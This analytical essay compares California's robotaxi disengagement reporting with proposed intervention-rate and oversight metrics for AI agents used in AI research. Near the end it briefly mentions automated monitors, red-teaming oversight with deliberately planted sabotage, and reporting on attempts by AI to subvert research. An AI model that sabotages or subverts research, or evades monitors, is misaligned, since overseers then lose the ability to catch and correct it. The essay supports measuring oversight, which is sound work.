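| Waymo | 1,454,137 | 110 | 13,219 |
| Cruise | 831,040 | 68 | 12,221 |

Baidu's first place is based on six disengagements in 108,300 miles. If disengagements occur at random at a steady rate, that count is compatible with a true average of anywhere from about 8,000 to 49,000 miles per disengagement. The same calculation for Waymo gives about 11,000 to 16,000. Baidu's cars could easily have been better than Waymo's, worse or equally good, even if both companies had counted disengagements the same way and driven on the same roads.

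The companies tested on different roads, and a company's own figures could change sharply when it moved its testing. Waymo reported 29,945 miles per disengagement for 2020 and 7,965 for 2021. It was expanding its tests in San Francisco, where the streets are much harder to drive than those of the Silicon Valley suburbs, and this is a likelier explanation for the drop than its software becoming that much worse. California's figures also excluded the miles Waymo drove in a suburb of Phoenix, Arizona, where it was already carrying passengers with nobody at the wheel.

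Analysts couldn't use the filings to correct for this by reweighting the rate by type of road, as one can for types of user. Companies gave the type of road for each disengagement but gave their miles only by vehicle and month, so they had not published the mileage needed to calculate a rate for city streets.

The reports also left out the most autonomous driving in California. Companies had to report only on testing, so they did not have to report miles driven under a commercial deployment permit.

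### The companies' objections

The best-known case against the ranking came from Kyle Vogt, co-founder of Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors. In *The Disengagement Myth* (2020), he argued that disengagements are not a meaningful sign that a self-driving car is ready for commercial use, because companies can choose easy roads and drivers sometimes take over as a courtesy to other road users, not because the car has failed. Vogt thought companies should instead show how their cars compare with human drivers in the same surroundings.

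Cruise had an interest in saying so, since Waymo had beaten it by about two to one in the previous year's filings. But Waymo, which had led for years, made much the same complaint a few weeks later.

A more serious objection is that the test driver works for the company whose figure will be published, and she can improve that figure most easily by waiting longer before she takes over. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a car meets 1,000 doubtful situations in 100,000 miles of testing and would handle 990 of them correctly. A driver who takes over every time records 1,000 disengagements, or one every 100 miles, and has no collisions. A driver who waits to see what the car does takes over only in the ten situations where it goes wrong, and in one of those she is too late and the car hits someone. Her company can report 10,000 miles per disengagement, which is 100 times better than the first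 driver's figure, even though the car is the same.

The filings don't establish whether any company encouraged its drivers to wait, but drivers may slow down without encouragement. In *Autonomous Vehicles: Disengagements, Accidents and Reaction Times*, Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016) used the early filings to calculate that test drivers took an average of 0.83 seconds to take control. Reaction times grew longer as the miles accumulated, which they attributed to growing trust. That trust might also lead drivers to leave more doubtful situations to the car, which would improve the published intervention rate even as supervision got worse.

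### What the reports made visible

The reports were more useful for following one company over a short period than for ranking several. Google's rate fell from 0.80 disengagements per 1,000 miles in its first filing to 0.20 in its second, which covered 2016. Google used much the same method in both filings, so the fourfold drop is decent evidence that its cars improved, though an easier mix of roads could have contributed.

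The companies' reports also showed what was going wrong. *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (Banerjee et al., 2018) analysed 5,328 disengagements from more than a million miles of driving. It used language-processing software to sort the written descriptions by cause, and traced 64% to problems in the machine-learning system, such as failing to perceive something or deciding too late. The researchers could not have found these causes from an average rate per mile. They needed a description of each disengagement, which the law required companies to provide.

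Another advantage of the legal duty was that Waymo had to file its 2021 figure even though it looked terrible. When Anthropic or OpenAI publishes an intervention rate, it does so voluntarily and can stop if the trend becomes embarrassing. CSET calls for better access to evidence on automated AI research for a similar reason.

### What California counts now

The DMV published its proposed rules in April 2025, revised them twice after public comment, and announced their adoption on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Some provisions took effect at once and others follow in stages.

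The DMV says it ended disengagement reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies instead report takeovers that respond to a malfunction or degradation that prevents the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving. The DMV wants data on actual performance problems, without what it calls "operational decisions or conservative safety practices", so a driver can now take over out of caution without worsening the company's statistics.

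The idea came from outside the department. The California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* supports the change partly because it avoids overreporting of routine deactivations, which commenters had described as burdensome. The regulated companies had long disliked the old measure and could still be right about it, but it is worth asking what the new one leaves out.

Suppose every sensor and computer in a car is working, but the software misjudges a gap in traffic and the driver grabs the wheel. Under the old rules, this was plainly a disengagement. The new rules' phrase "malfunction or degradation" is open to interpretation, and a company could decide that it doesn't cover a single misjudgement by a working system. The new count would then exclude some of the errors that drivers are there to catch, as well as precautionary takeovers. Other new requirements may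 make up for part of this loss, since the DMV also collects data on hard braking, collisions, miles travelled and immobilised vehicles.

The last of these applies only to cars without a driver on board. It gives driverless operation its own count. Disengagements never measured driverless operation very well, because there is no driver to disengage the system.

Test miles now also count toward permission to deploy. Before a company can apply to deploy ordinary cars, it must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one. Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles at each stage. The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe, with a description of the evidence. The DMV will consider several kinds of evidence rather than judge safety by one ratio, and it can ask for more.

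### Help from people outside the car

In 2022, Cruise reported nine disengagements in 863,111 miles of testing with safety drivers, or one every 95,901 miles. In November 2023, after California had suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, the *New York Times* reported another kind of help, in which Cruise's staff intervened to assist its vehicles every 2.5 to five miles. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, replied that the cars were getting remote assistance 2–4% of the time.

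The two figures differ by a factor of about 20,000 to 40,000, but they don't contradict each other. A remote assistant typically answers a question from the car, such as whether it may drive around a parked lorry, while the car continues to steer and brake. For a coding agent, this would be a clarification question, not an intervention. But 95,901 miles was far more than the distance a Cruise car could travel without human help.

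In a 2024 post, Waymo described a system it calls fleet response. When a car encounters something ambiguous, such as an unusual arrangement of traffic cones, it can request context or a suggested path from a person, but it remains in control of the driving. Delays in this help left cars waiting in the road during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo's cars can treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person. According to Waymo, they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed.

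In February 2026, Waymo told Senator Ed Markey that around 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. This staffing figure sets a rough limit on how much help the cars can receive, but it isn't enough to work out how often they request it. The limit also depends on how long each request takes. If the assistants are busy half the time and a request takes 30 seconds, they could handle 4,200 requests an hour, or 1.4 per car. If a request takes ten seconds, they could handle 4.2 per car each hour.

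California's new rules set licensing and training standards for remote drivers, who operate a car from a distance, and for remote assistants, who only advise it. The DMV's announcement does not list requests for remote advice among the new metrics.

### People who finish the agent's work

AI agents can have hidden human helpers too. Shivam's *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous* describes a test at Meta that Reuters uncovered in 2026. Meta's personal agent, Muse, can telephone businesses to book appointments or ask for quotes. Some calls fail for reasons that have little to do with the agent's skill. For example, one insurance company kept hanging up when it recognised an AI caller. Meta therefore gave half of its employees a "human concierge", which lets Muse pass a request to a contractor who makes the call. Human callers succeeded 95–98% of the time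 in tests, according to an internal post, and AI-only calls succeeded less often.

Suppose Muse completes 70 of 100 calls and its users make the other 30 themselves. If the company then adds contractors who complete those 30, an intervention rate that counts only users' actions would fall from 30% to zero, although the agent completes the same 70 calls as before. Contractors who take over a task that has already begun intervene in it as much as a user would, but this rate leaves their interventions out.

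Meta's test was internal, and a spokesperson said the company would release the feature only with proper disclosures. Other companies have been vague. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, acknowledged "human oversight providing occasional support" for its shopping agent but didn't disclose how often people intervened or how much they did.

Google was more forthcoming in 2019 about Duplex, its system for booking restaurant tables by phone. About a quarter of calls began with a human caller, and 15% of those that began with the AI needed a human to intervene. At those rates, people take part in about 36 of every 100 calls, and the AI completes about 64 alone, rather than the 85 that the intervention rate by itself would suggest. An intervention rate calculated only on the tasks that an agent starts leaves out the tasks that the company gave to people instead.

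### How far the comparison holds

A mile is a much better unit than a turn because its length is fixed, while the length of a turn varies with the product and even with the interventions themselves. California had a uniform unit and a single legal definition of a disengagement, yet its figures still weren't comparable across companies. Developers of AI agents have neither, so a ranking of agents by interventions per turn would deserve even less trust than the rankings of cars did.

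The supervisors differ even more. A test driver is trained and sits in the car, and the DMV expects her to watch the road, the vehicle's behaviour and the automated system, and to be able to take over immediately. A person using a coding agent may be in a meeting, running three other agents, or unable to read code. If a test driver does nothing for an hour, it is reasonable to assume that she saw nothing alarming, but an agent's user who does nothing may not have looked.

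Mistakes on the road also tend to become apparent quickly. A driver can see the car drift towards a cyclist, while a defect in a booking system may go unnoticed until the summer timetable begins. California also required companies to report collisions within ten days, so readers could see that something was wrong if a company's disengagements fell while its collisions rose. Nobody keeps a comparable public record of agents' ordinary mistakes.

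Sample size is less of a problem for agents than for self-driving cars. Baidu's six events were too few to show much about its true rate. A popular coding agent produces so many turns that chance hardly affects its rate, so almost all the uncertainty is about what the count means.

The incentives are also less predictable. Every company testing cars wanted a low intervention rate, but an AI developer might want a low one to sell its agents and a high one to reassure the public that people remain in charge. Chan and colleagues note similar pressures on related measures. Evidence that human-AI teams outperform AI alone could undermine the marketing of agents, while the opposite result could provoke fears about unemployment or loss of control. They also suggest that researchers may understate how much AI contributed to an important decision to protect their reputations.

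A developer has less influence over its customers than a car company has over its test drivers. It can't order customers to wait before pressing Escape, though it can change the product so that they have less reason to press it. AI laboratories resemble car companies more closely when they use agents internally, because the people supervising the agents work for the company that publishes the intervention rate. If a laboratory set its teams a target for fewer interventions, a researcher with doubts about an agent's experiment would face much the same pressure to hold off as a test driver who waits one more second before taking over.

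### Proposals for AI developers

None of the main proposals for reporting on AI agents would standardise an intervention rate. OpenAI comes closest to asking for a legal duty. In the September post that contained its intervention figure, it wrote that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track" their progress towards recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. It also hopes that publishing its methods will help the field develop shared measurement standards. But OpenAI doesn't specify in the post which measures the law should require, or define "interventions". A law that required companies to report interventions without defining them would create a worse version of California's problem, because California did provide a definition.

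Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with measures of how well it oversees its agents and how it allocates computing power. The oversight measure is the closest to an intervention rate, but it mostly counts the work of automated monitors. A second laboratory using the same measure with a stricter monitor would report more blocks for identical agents. Anthropic wants other laboratories to publish similar figures regularly. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, it concedes that no standard method exists yet and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks.

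Anthropic also plans to bring in outside evaluators from several organisations, who would work inside the company with about as much access as its own risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor metrics such as these. They could also check whether the company applies its own definition honestly, a problem California never fully solved, by sampling sessions and confirming that each event belongs in the count. Even audited rates wouldn't be comparable between companies that count different things, such as presses of the Escape key at one laboratory and follow-up messages at another.

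An early example shows how much the public might learn from such access. Anthropic let METR's researchers examine confidential evidence for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but kept the right to redact whatever wasn't already public. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but allowed METR to say so. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would help others speed up. He also said the assessment was separate from the planned evaluators, so their terms may differ.

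The argument for secrecy is weaker for an intervention rate, because a rival learns little about how to train a model from the number of times researchers pressed Escape. A laboratory could publish its definition of an intervention, the number of sessions and the number of interventions without describing any experiments. A breakdown by type of research would be more sensitive.

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for the automation of AI research. None is an intervention rate, but four would provide information that an intervention rate lacks.

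| Metric | What the company would record | What it adds to an intervention rate |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher time allocation | Time spent directing agents and reviewing or debugging their work | Review that ends without a correction |
| Oversight effectiveness retrospectives | Defects in agents' output, by how closely people had reviewed it | Mistakes that nobody caught at the time |
| Oversight red-teaming | The share of deliberately planted sabotage that oversight detects | A catch rate with a known number of problems |
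| AI permission lists | The actions agents may take at each level of human approval | Latitude granted |

The retrospectives would be the most valuable of these, since they could show whether a low intervention rate reflects a reliable agent or an inattentive supervisor. They are also among the hardest to carry out. Chan and colleagues rate their feasibility as low to moderate, partly because companies may disagree about what counts as a defect, and partly because "human review" may mean a quick glance at one company and a detailed audit at another. Test-driver interventions have a similar problem, because their number depends on how cautious the driver is. Permission lists are much easier to compile, and Chan and colleagues recommend starting with them.

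Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report to governments confidentially, possibly with totals published for the whole industry. This would remove the temptation that rankings create, because a company gains little from lowering a count that nobody outside government can see. But it would also prevent outsiders from following a single company and studying its failures, which was the greatest strength of the disengagement reports. The metrics proposed for this reporting cover high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI to subvert research, and spending on computing power, and include none of the four in the table.

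A government could also regulate the interventions themselves instead of the reporting. Anthropic advises against requiring people to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. It would prefer regulators to ask whether people can monitor an agent and step in when it matters. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this advice, since compulsory prompts make the agents it sells less attractive, but the evidence on habitual approval supports it. Requiring approval for every action would guarantee a high number of human contacts, but users could comply by clicking "allow" without reviewing the actions.

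But the evidence behind the advice comes largely from programmers. Anthropic itself observes that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can test it, compare versions and review it before release. Where checking an agent's work takes as much expertise as doing it, as it may in medicine or law, a person who steps in only when something looks wrong might step in too late. For irreversible actions, such as sending a payment or a prescription, requiring approval could be worth the inconvenience even if the person refuses only one request in a hundred.
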